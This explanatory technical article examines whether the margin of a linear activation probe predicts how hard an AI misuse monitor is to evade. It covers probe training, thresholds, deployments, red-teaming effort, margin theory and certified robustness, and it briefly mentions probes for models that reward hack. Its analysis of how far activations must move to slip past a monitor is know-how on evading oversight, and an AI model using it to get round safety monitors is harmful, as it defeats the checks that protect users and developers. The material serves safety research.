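# Does the margin of a linear probe predict how hard an activation monitor is to evade?

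## Activation monitors and the question about margin

An activation monitor flags inputs that look harmful by reading a large language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Many other safeguards use a second model to read the conversation and classify it. The detector in an activation monitor is often a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers in machine learning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all described using activation probes in documents published in 2026.

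Anyone who wants a model's help with something harmful has a reason to reword the request until the monitor stops flagging it. A linear probe has a flat boundary between what it flags and what it lets through. A prompt's margin is its distance from that boundary, and some prompts have much larger margins than others. A prompt with a large margin may seem hard to reword into one that the monitor misses.

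### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, often thousands of numbers long, that the model computes at a given layer and token position. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these vectors as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to human readers.

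A linear probe boils the list down to one number. It scores an activation *h* as

*w*·*h* + *b*

where *w* holds one weight for each number in the activation and *b* is a fixed offset. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and then adds *b*. A higher score means that the activation looks more like those of harmful prompts.

The weights and the offset are learned from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained probes at Google DeepMind. They collected prompts labelled harmful or harmless, ran each one through the language model, and saved the activations from one layer near the middle. An optimiser then adjusted the probe's weights. At each step it converted the probe's scores into probabilities, compared them with the labels, and changed the weights to reduce the difference,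 penalising confident mistakes most heavily. This training did not change the language model. The researchers then tested the probe on prompts not used in training.

None of this takes much data or time by the standards of the field. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., Anthropic, 2025) used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live model, trained a probe to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones as a small demonstration. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, nearly all of it spent collecting activations.

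A prompt has many tokens, and therefore many activations, but the monitor has to produce a single output. The simplest solution is to average over all the tokens. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that averaging works poorly on long inputs, because the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text and so barely change the average. They did better by scoring each token separately, keeping a running average that favours recent tokens, and taking the highest value that average reached.

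Anthropic's later system has to judge a conversation while the model is still writing its reply. The label covers the whole exchange, but an exchange that turns harmful may open innocently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore concentrated training on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it can score an innocent opening as harmless without being penalized. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, to stop one odd token from setting off an alarm, and joined the activations from all layers into a single long vector. Even with these additions, the score is still *w*·*h* + *b*. But Google's best probes pass the activations through a small neural network before scoring them, so their boundaries need not be flat.

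### The threshold, and how to count mistakes

The monitor flags an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Two rates describe how well the threshold works: the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged, and recall, which is the share of harmful inputs flagged.

Suppose a probe scores four harmful prompts at 3.1, 2.2, 1.4 and −0.3, and five harmless prompts at 1.7, 0.2, −0.8, −1.5 and −2.6. With the threshold at 1.0, the monitor flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones, so recall is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 2.0 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the harmful prompt that scored 1.4, and recall drops to 50%.

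A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. The nine prompts make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompts with scores of 3.1 and 2.2 each score higher than all five harmless ones, the prompt at 1.4 scores higher than four, and the prompt at −0.3 scores higher than three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The toxicity probe in *Undercurrent* reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 on held-out comments.

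A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 may still be useless. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, so developers care mostly about performance at very low rates, which make up a small part of the ROC curve. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the ordinary AUROC with a version that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

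Another common practice is to fix the false positive rate and report recall at that rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that uses no probe, in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses its own conversations after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful. Recall also depends on the source of the labels, which here is the stronger classifier.

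Choosing a threshold requires judging which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. They wanted the monitor to almost never flag ordinary traffic, and they accepted some false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks.

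### Why developers use probes, and where

Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. According to Kramár and colleagues, checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. Even using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes to answer. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the extra cost of a simple probe, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model.

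A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) uses a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap, with probes performing about as well as medium-sized language model monitors while using about a millionth of the computation.

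Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from classifiers that read text. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests, the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. This is one reason developers tend to follow a probe with a check that uses more compute instead of relying on the probe by itself.

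Anthropic built its system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the scores from both. For a month from December 1, 2025, the company ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where its verdicts did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The security company NeuralTrust describes a similar design for the cybersecurity safeguards of the later Claude Opus 5.

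Google has deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment. Their study covers only probes on users' inputs, whereas Anthropic's probe also monitors the model's reply. OpenAI's monitoring instead targets the model's own conduct. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for catching models that earn a high score on a task by cheating.

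In the simplest two-stage design, the probe runs first, and an input that scores below its threshold never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and warned that a small loss of quality in the first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage.

### What a margin might predict

An input evades a monitor if it keeps its harmful purpose but scores below the threshold. Recall on an ordinary test set is a poor guide to how hard evasion is, because nobody wrote the test prompts to evade the probe. The test set in the 2025 Anthropic study included prompts from red-teamers, people who test safeguards by trying to break them, but they had been attacking other classifiers and didn't know about the probes. The study therefore concludes that only direct attacks on the probes could show whether they are robust.

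Direct attacks take a lot of work. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours on the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and that was one configuration of one system. The result is also never final, since a failed search shows only that those people found nothing in the time they had. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single strategy that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions from an earlier version of the system, but experts outside the programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found strategies that worked on all of them.

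Red-teaming would also have to be repeated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a monitor is tied to the activations of one version of a model, so an update puts its reliability in doubt again. Developers also train far more probes than they deploy, and running a thousand-hour red-teaming exercise on every candidate would be impractical. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation prompts.

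Measuring the margin takes very little work compared with red-teaming. The margin is the distance in activation space from an activation to the boundary set by the threshold, and it is positive when the activation lies on the correct side. A developer can compute it from the single forward pass, or run of the model, that produces the activation. If margins predicted how well a monitor resists prompts optimised to evade it, a developer could compare candidate probes in an afternoon, recheck a monitor after each model update, and reserve red-teaming for the cases that look weak.

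The reasoning from a large margin to a robust monitor has three premises:

1. A large margin means that the activation must move far before the monitor's decision changes.
2. Moving the activation far requires a large or unusual change to the prompt.
3. Large or unusual changes that preserve the prompt's harmful purpose are hard to find.

If all three premises hold, prompts with large margins should be hard to turn into evasions, and a probe that gives harmful prompts large margins should make a robust monitor. Each premise needs to be examined separately.

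## How the margin of a linear probe is defined and computed

The boundary of a linear probe is the set of activations whose score equals the threshold. If each activation consisted of only two numbers, the boundary would be a straight line. With thousands of numbers, it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The margin is the distance from an activation to the nearest point on the boundary.

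### From score to distance

If the threshold is zero, the boundary consists of the activations for which *w*·*h* + *b* = 0. Moving an activation changes its score only to the extent that it moves along *w*, which is perpendicular to the boundary, so the shortest path to the boundary follows *w*.

The length of *w*, written ‖*w*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A step of length *m* against *w* subtracts *m*·*w*/‖*w*‖ from the activation. That lowers the score by *m*(*w*·*w*)/‖*w*‖, which equals *m*‖*w*‖. Each unit of distance therefore costs ‖*w*‖ points of score, and an activation that starts at *w*·*h* + *b* reaches zero after a distance of

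(*w*·*h* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖

A monitor with threshold *t* stops flagging once the score falls to *t*, so the activation has less far to go:

margin = (*w*·*h* + *b* − *t*) / ‖*w*‖

For a harmless prompt, whose correct side is below the threshold, the sign flips.

For example, a toy probe with *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −5 gives a harmful prompt with activation *h* = (5, 5) a score of 15 + 20 − 5 = 30. Since ‖*w*‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, the margin with the threshold at zero is 30/5 = 6. Moving six units from *h* in the direction opposite to *w*/‖*w*‖ = (0.6, 0.8) reaches the nearest boundary point, (5 − 3.6, 5 − 4.8) = (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. Raising the threshold to 10 moves the boundary closer to *h*, which reduces the margin to (30 − 10)/5 = 4.

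Doubling both weights and the offset raises the score to 60 and ‖*w*‖ to 10, so with the threshold at zero the margin is still 6. The boundary has not moved, because 6*h*₁ + 8*h*₂ − 10 = 0 describes the same line as 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ − 5 = 0. A nonzero threshold has to double as well. If the developer leaves a threshold of 10 unchanged, the boundary moves and the margin is 5 instead of 4.

Many monitors report a probability instead of a score. Kramár and colleagues pass the score *s* through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and compare the result with a threshold between 0 and 1. A probability threshold of τ corresponds to a score threshold of ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so 0.9 becomes about 2.2. Converting probabilities to scores is useful because very different margins can give nearly the same probability. Scores of 20 and 30 both round to a probability of 1.000, although for the toy probe they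 correspond to margins of 4 and 6.

The formula also requires a single activation. For a probe that averages over tokens, this is the average activation, since averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average. For a probe that takes the highest score over many tokens, the margin of the top-scoring token is only a lower bound on the movement needed, because every other token above the threshold must also fall below it.

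The formula is less informative for a monitor without a flat boundary. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a monitor built at Reflection AI that feeds the activations through a small recurrent network and applies the final weights to that network's output. For this monitor, the formula gives a distance between the network's outputs, and no fixed factor converts that into a distance between activations.

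### Four quantities called margin

Researchers use the word "margin" for a probe's raw score, for the distance of one input from the probe's decision boundary, and for the smallest or average distance over a dataset, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) builds a detector of unsafe prompts from the margins at every layer of a model. Its "linear margin" is the probe's score, not divided by ‖*w*‖. Skipping the division does no harm there because a second classifier learns how much weight to give the scores.

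For a single linear probe, the margin and the score rank prompts in the same order, because computing the margin subtracts the same threshold from every score and divides by the same ‖*w*‖. If the margin predicts which prompts are hard to turn into evasions, the score predicts it equally well. When a developer compares different probes, however, the margin and the score can rank them differently. A probe with weights three times as large as another's produces scores three times as large, but its harmful prompts may be no farther from the boundary.

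The smallest and average margins depend on the dataset as well as the probe. Suppose the toy probe scores three harmful prompts at 30, 10 and 2. Their margins are 6, 2 and 0.4, so the average is 2.8 and the smallest is 0.4. A reader can't tell from the average that one prompt is almost on the boundary, but the smallest margin depends entirely on that prompt, which may be mislabeled.

Sim and Park also compute a "centroid margin", the difference between an activation's distance to the mean unsafe activation and its distance to the mean safe one. This difference is zero on the plane halfway between the two means, but elsewhere it isn't the distance to that plane. By the triangle inequality, it can't exceed the distance between the means, however far the activation is from the plane.

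AUROC can't replace any of these because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tracks probes for 164 programming constructs over the training of a language model. The median AUROC was 1.000 at every checkpoint after training began, while the median margin on held-out prompts rose from 3.2 in the untrained model to 16.5, then fell to 14.8 by the end. The margin began to fall at the same point as the raw size of the model's response, so part of the decline may reflect a change of scale.

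### Scaling the activations changes the margin

Developers often standardise activations before they train a probe, as Sim and Park do, by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The margin is then measured in standard deviations, so the same change in the original activations counts as a smaller distance when it is made to a highly variable entry.

Suppose the two activation entries in the toy example have standard deviations of 4 and 1.25. For the probe to give every activation the same score as before, and so flag the same prompts, its weights on the standardised entries must be 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × 1.25 = 5. This weight vector has length 13, so standardising reduces the margin of the prompt at (5, 5) from 6 to 30/13 ≈ 2.3. It also moves the nearest boundary point, in the original coordinates, from (1.4, 0.2) to about (−3.5, 3.9).

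Standardising before training can also change the boundary. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, show that rescaling the data and then fitting a simple classifier is often equivalent to fitting a different classifier to the original data. For example, rescaling turns the line between the class means into the direction used by naive Bayes, which treats the entries as independent.

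Margins at different layers are similarly hard to compare, because activations at one layer may have much larger norms than at another. If the activations at layer 30 were exactly ten times those at layer 10, a probe at layer 30 would make the same decisions with ten times the margin. Dividing each margin by the typical activation norm at its layer removes this effect without changing how the prompts at that layer rank by margin.

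Dividing each margin by the norm of its activation is a bigger change, because it can put prompts in a different order from the monitor's scores. The prompt at (5, 5) has a norm of about 7.1, so its relative margin is 6/7.1 ≈ 0.85, which means that the activation must move by 85% of its length to reach the boundary. Another prompt with the same margin of 6 but a norm of 70 would have a relative margin below 0.09. Relative margins make most sense when the probe reads activations already scaled to a common length. Alfano and colleagues scale them with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. They chose it because the language model applies the same operation before its sublayers, the components that read the activation. If an activation's overall length has little effect on the model, a margin that grows with that length exaggerates how far the prompt is from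 the boundary.

### Which margin each training method maximises

A support vector machine (SVM) is the classifier that maximises the smallest margin. In its basic form, it finds the shortest *w* for which every harmful training example scores at least 1 and every harmless one at most −1. The closest examples then score exactly 1 or −1 and lie 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary, so the shortest *w* gives the largest distance. No *w* can meet this requirement if no hyperplane separates the classes, so the soft-margin SVM allows violations but penalises them with weight *C*.

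The average margin has a simpler solution. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations of the harmful and harmless examples. Harmful examples contribute (*w*·*h* + *b*)/‖*w*‖ to the average, and harmless ones contribute the same expression with a minus sign. If the classes are the same size, the offset cancels and leaves

average margin = ½ *w*·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖*w*‖

For a *w* of fixed length, the average margin over both classes is largest when *w* points along μ₁ − μ₀. A difference-of-means probe uses that direction, and its average margin is half the distance between the two means. Raising the threshold reduces the margin of every harmful example and increases that of every harmless one by the same amount, so the average does not change. The average can therefore be large even when the harmful prompts are close to the boundary.

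Carmichael and Marron place the boundary of this probe halfway between the means, whereas *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) places it through the origin. The difference matters little for a monitor, because the developer sets the threshold separately.

The probe direction that maximizes the smallest margin can be very different from the one that maximizes the average margin. This happens, for example, when the harmful examples are at (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the harmless ones are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −10).

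| Probe | Direction of *w* | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference of means | (1, 5) | 0.2 | 5.1 |

The smallest margin cannot exceed 1 for any boundary, because the nearest harmful and harmless examples are two units apart. The difference-of-means probe has an average margin five times as large, but the example at (1, 0) is almost on its boundary.

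Carmichael and Marron prove that the soft-margin SVM has exactly the difference-of-means direction when the classes are balanced and *C* is small enough, and that it becomes the basic SVM when the classes are separable and *C* is large enough. With unbalanced classes and a small *C*, the offset *b* goes to infinity and the classifier assigns everything to the larger class. This happens because *b* no longer cancels in the formula for the average margin when one class has more examples, so moving *b* in that class's favour raises the average without limit.

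Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, has no margin in its objective. It minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the score of a harmful example or minus the score of a harmless one. If some hyperplane separates the examples, no finite *w* minimises this loss, because scaling up any *w* that separates them always lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening *w*, although the direction of *w* can still converge.

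Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when the classes are separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights toward the maximum-margin direction, which is also the SVM's. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score improves. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary, which are the ones that determine the SVM's solution. The proof covers probes without an offset *b*. Treating *b* as one more weight leads to a slightly different boundary, because the quantity minimized is then ‖*w*‖² + *b*² instead of ‖*w*‖².

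Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin extremely slowly. After *t* steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/*t*, but the gap between the probe's smallest margin and the best possible one shrinks only as 1/log *t*. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that no loss in a broad family does better with a fixed step size, but that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks closes the gap much faster, roughly as log *t*/√*t*.

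A developer who watches the loss on validation data will probably stop long before then. Soudry and colleagues showed that if the maximum-margin probe gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually rises, because as the weights grow, the probe assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. This can happen while the share of misclassified examples is still falling, so they recommend watching the error rate instead.

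The choice of optimiser also affects which margin training maximises. Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends to maximise the smallest score divided by the largest single weight, instead of by ‖*w*‖. Practical versions of Adam include a small constant for numerical stability, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that this constant eventually steers Adam toward the ordinary maximum margin, but only long after the probe classifies every training example correctly. Batch size can also affect which margin Adam maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the ordinary maximum-margin direction if it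 sees one example at a time.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 steps on the full dataset with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. None of these theorems covers that procedure exactly, but together they give no reason to expect it to produce a maximum-margin probe.

It is also unclear whether a developer should want a maximum-margin probe. When activations have at least as many entries as there are training examples, a hyperplane can usually separate the examples even if some labels are wrong. The maximum-margin boundary must then accommodate every mistaken label. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They show that the expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable as the training set grows if training stops at the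 right moment, but is infinite if training runs to its limit. For a broad class of problems, a probe that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best achievable error rate, while one stopped early needs only polynomially many.

Early stopping works much like L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on ‖*w*‖² to the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that for each stopping time there is a penalty strength whose solution points within 45 degrees of the early-stopped one. Both methods leave the probe somewhere between the two rows of the table. When the weights start at zero, every example counts equally in the first step of gradient descent, so with balanced classes that step points exactly along the difference of means. Later steps turn toward the maximum-margin direction. A strong penalty or an early stop keeps the probe near the start of this path,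 where the average margin is large but the smallest margin may be tiny.

We therefore can't tell what kind of margin a probe has just from knowing that it was trained by logistic regression. One way to check is to train an SVM on the same activations and compare the two. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) does this for probes on frozen embeddings, measuring the difference in average margin and the angle between the two weight vectors.

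### What margin theory covers

Machine learning researchers value large margins because of theorems relating them to generalisation, the accuracy of a classifier on examples it was not trained on. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains how these theorems apply to logistic regression. When there are more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions fit the training data, and some of them fail on new data. Gradient descent converges towards the direction with the largest margin, and the theorems limit that direction's error on new data.

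Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the sharpest of these bounds. Draw *n* training examples independently from some distribution, and suppose that none has a norm above *R* and that the probe classifies all of them correctly with a margin of at least γ. Write *g* for γ/*R*, and suppose that *g* is at least 1/√*n*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

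error on a new draw ≤ *c* · [ ln(e*g*²*n*) / (*g*²*n*) + ln(e/δ) / *n* ]

where *c* is a constant that the theorem does not specify. A fuller version tolerates some training examples with smaller margins and adds their share to the bound.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which makes the result attractive for activations with thousands of entries. The margin enters only as a fraction of *R*, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change the result. With 70,000 examples and *g* = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is about 0.011. Halving the margin raises it to about 0.035. The proof relies on a large-margin classifier still working after its weights are coarsely rounded. Rounding leaves relatively few distinct classifiers, so it is less likely that one of them fits the training data by luck.

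The theorem bounds the probability that the probe misclassifies a new example drawn at random from the training distribution. The bound doesn't cover a prompt that an adversary finds by trying a thousand rewordings and keeping the one with the lowest score, because the adversary selected that prompt for the probe's mistake. Even if the error rate is one in a million, any number of evasions can exist, as long as ordinary users almost never write them. Adding known attacks to the training set extends the bound to new examples drawn from the enlarged mixture, but the adversary can then search for a prompt that the retrained probe misses.

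A probe's accuracy can drop sharply even when nobody is searching for inputs that evade it. In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averages over tokens missed about 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of very long ones, which were absent from its training data. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) defines generalisation as performance on similarly distributed data and treats performance on shifted or adversarial data separately. Mouton found that even on similarly distributed data, large margins in deep image classifiers often did not correlate strongly with accuracy.

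Any protection a margin gives against adversarial inputs must be geometric. An activation six units above the boundary stays above it after any shift shorter than six units, even if an adversary chose the shift.

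## What the margin guarantees about activations

For a linear probe, an activation with a large margin must move far before the monitor's decision changes. This is a theorem with a short proof, and it holds even against an adversary who knows all the weights.

### The shortest change that alters the decision

Suppose a monitor flags a prompt with activation *h*, and the activation then shifts by a vector *δ*. The score changes from *w*·*h* + *b* to *w*·*h* + *b* + *w*·*δ*. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of the extra term to the product of the two vectors' lengths:

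|*w*·*δ*| ≤ ‖*w*‖ ‖*δ*‖

The score can therefore fall by at most ‖*w*‖‖*δ*‖. It has to fall by ‖*w*‖ times the margin to reach the threshold, so no change shorter than the margin can alter the decision.

A change slightly longer than the margin can turn a positive score negative if it points directly against *w*, because each unit moved in that direction lowers the score by the full ‖*w*‖. In the toy example with *w* = (3, 4), a score of 30 and a margin of 6, moving the activation 5.9 units against *w* leaves a score of 0.5, and moving it 6.1 units leaves −0.5.

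A certified radius is a distance within which a classifier's decision provably cannot change. For a linear probe, the margin is a certified radius and also the exact distance at which the decision can first change.

Few other classifiers allow such a precise answer. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), explains that for common neural networks the exact problem is NP-complete, and so impractical for large networks. A faster approach uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how far a function's output moves per unit of change in its input. Dividing the gap between score and threshold by this constant gives a certified radius, but it is usually smaller than the true distance because the constant must cover the steepest point in the input space. A linear probe's score is equally steep everywhere, with Lipschitz constant ‖*w*‖, so the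 division gives the true distance.

The margin is no longer an exact distance when a monitor combines several probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes monitors that flag a token if any one of several probes fires. The largest of the probes' margins is still a certified radius, but evasion can take a larger change because the activation has to get past all the boundaries. If one probe fires when the first entry is positive and another when the second is, an activation at (3, 4) has margins of 3 and 4. The nearest activation that neither probe flags is (0, 0), five units away.

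Margins differ from prompt to prompt, so the guarantee for a whole monitor is a curve. For each radius *r*, the curve gives the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags with a margin above *r*. A developer can compute it from ordinary scores by raising the threshold by *r*‖*w*‖ and recalculating recall. In the toy example, the three harmful prompts score 30, 10 and 2, so the probe flags all of them when the threshold is zero. At a radius of 1, the threshold rises to 5 and the certified recall is two out of three.

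Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A harmful prompt that scores −20 on the toy probe lies four units on the wrong side of the boundary, and the same inequality proves that the monitor will still miss it after any change shorter than four units. Brau and colleagues also use linear classifiers to show that a classifier can be certifiable without being robust. A linear classifier always has a certificate, but if its margins are small, its certified radii are small too.

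### Why randomised smoothing adds nothing

Most research on certification concerns image classifiers, which have no simple formula for the distance to the boundary. Randomised smoothing gets around this by replacing the classifier with a majority vote. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for the vote. With two classes, if a share *p* of the noisy copies receives the winning label, no change shorter than

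*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.977 becomes about 2.

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it can be used on very large networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change of length below 0.5. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the unaltered images.

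Applied to a linear probe, the method goes in a circle. Noise in the activation shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖, so a noisy copy stays above the threshold with probability Φ(margin/σ). Putting that into the formula gives

*R* = σ × margin/σ = margin

and the noise level cancels out. For a margin of 6, noise with σ = 3 leaves about 97.7% of copies above the threshold, and 3 × 2 = 6. With σ = 12 only 69% stay above it, which corresponds to half a standard deviation, and 12 × 0.5 is again 6. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote always agrees with the original classifier, since more than half of the noisy copies fall on the side where the activation itself lies. And they prove that a change just longer than *R* flips the vote, as it would flip the probe.

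In practice, smoothing certifies a smaller radius than the formula does, because it estimates *p* from a limited number of noisy copies. Suppose σ = 1, an activation has a margin of 6, and the probe flags all 1,000 noisy copies of it. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that *p* is at least 0.993, so the certified radius is about 2.5.

The two radii agree because the smoothing theorem has to hold for every classifier that would give the observed share of votes, and the proof shows that the easiest of these to overturn is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the change. Other classifiers may be much more robust than the theorem can show. Cohen and colleagues construct one for which the theorem certifies a radius close to zero, although no change of any size can alter its vote. Smoothing could be useful for monitors with curved boundaries, such as Reflection AI's recurrent network, but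 the certificate would apply to the vote and not to the monitor as built.

### Other ways to measure a change

The proof so far measures a change by its Euclidean length. Suppose instead that each entry of the activation may change by up to ε. The score falls most when every entry with a positive weight drops by ε and every entry with a negative weight rises by ε. The total fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the toy probe the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so the certified radius is 30/7 ≈ 4.3. This is smaller than the Euclidean radius of 6, but it allows both entries to change by 4.3 at once, which is a change of Euclidean length about 6.1.

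Every norm, or measure of a vector's size, has a dual norm. The dual norm of *w* is the largest value *w*·*δ* can take when *δ* has size 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, for any norm, the breaking distance of a linear classifier is the gap between score and threshold divided by the dual norm of *w*. The proof replaces Cauchy-Schwarz with Hölder's inequality, its extension to other norms.

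| Size of a change | Dual norm of *w* = (3, 4) | Certified radius at a score of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 6 |
| Largest change in any entry | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4.3 |
| Sum of the changes in all entries | max(3, 4) = 4 | 7.5 |

The choice of norm matters far more when activations have thousands of entries. If a probe has 4,096 weights of equal size, the sum of the absolute weights is 64 times ‖*w*‖. An activation with a Euclidean margin of 6 has a certified radius of 6/64 ≈ 0.09 when the limit applies to each entry separately. A probe with a single nonzero weight has a radius of 6 by both measures. Two probes with the same Euclidean margin can therefore differ 64-fold in the size of the small, simultaneous changes they withstand.

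Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use this effect to argue for sparsity. They compress images into a few components before classifying them, and show that components built from fewer pixels tend to reduce the dual norm of the combined weights. But sparser compression can also reduce the score, so the radius may not grow. In experiments on small images, they fed the compressed images to a small neural network, and its accuracy fell more gradually under strong attacks when the components were sparse.

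### Worst-case and random changes

The breaking distance applies to a change directly towards the boundary. A change of length *r* at an angle θ to −*w* moves the activation only *r* cos θ towards the boundary. At 60 degrees, the change must be twice as long as the margin to reach the boundary.

In high dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to *w*. The squares of the 4,096 components of a unit vector add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096 and a typical component is about 1/64. A random displacement of length *r* therefore changes the signed distance to the boundary by about *r*/64, and is as likely to move the activation away from the boundary as towards it. For a displacement of length 6, the shift is about 0.09.

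*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves bounds on how long random displacements can be while changing a classifier's decision in no more than a given share of cases. For a linear classifier, this maximum length grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a share of 1%, the bounds place it between 20 and 44 times the margin. A normal approximation gives about 27.5 times the margin, or a length of 165 for an activation with a margin of 6.

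Random noise is therefore a poor test of a monitor. Adding a random displacement of length 60 to that activation would change the decision less than once in a billion trials, although a well-chosen displacement of length 6 would change it.

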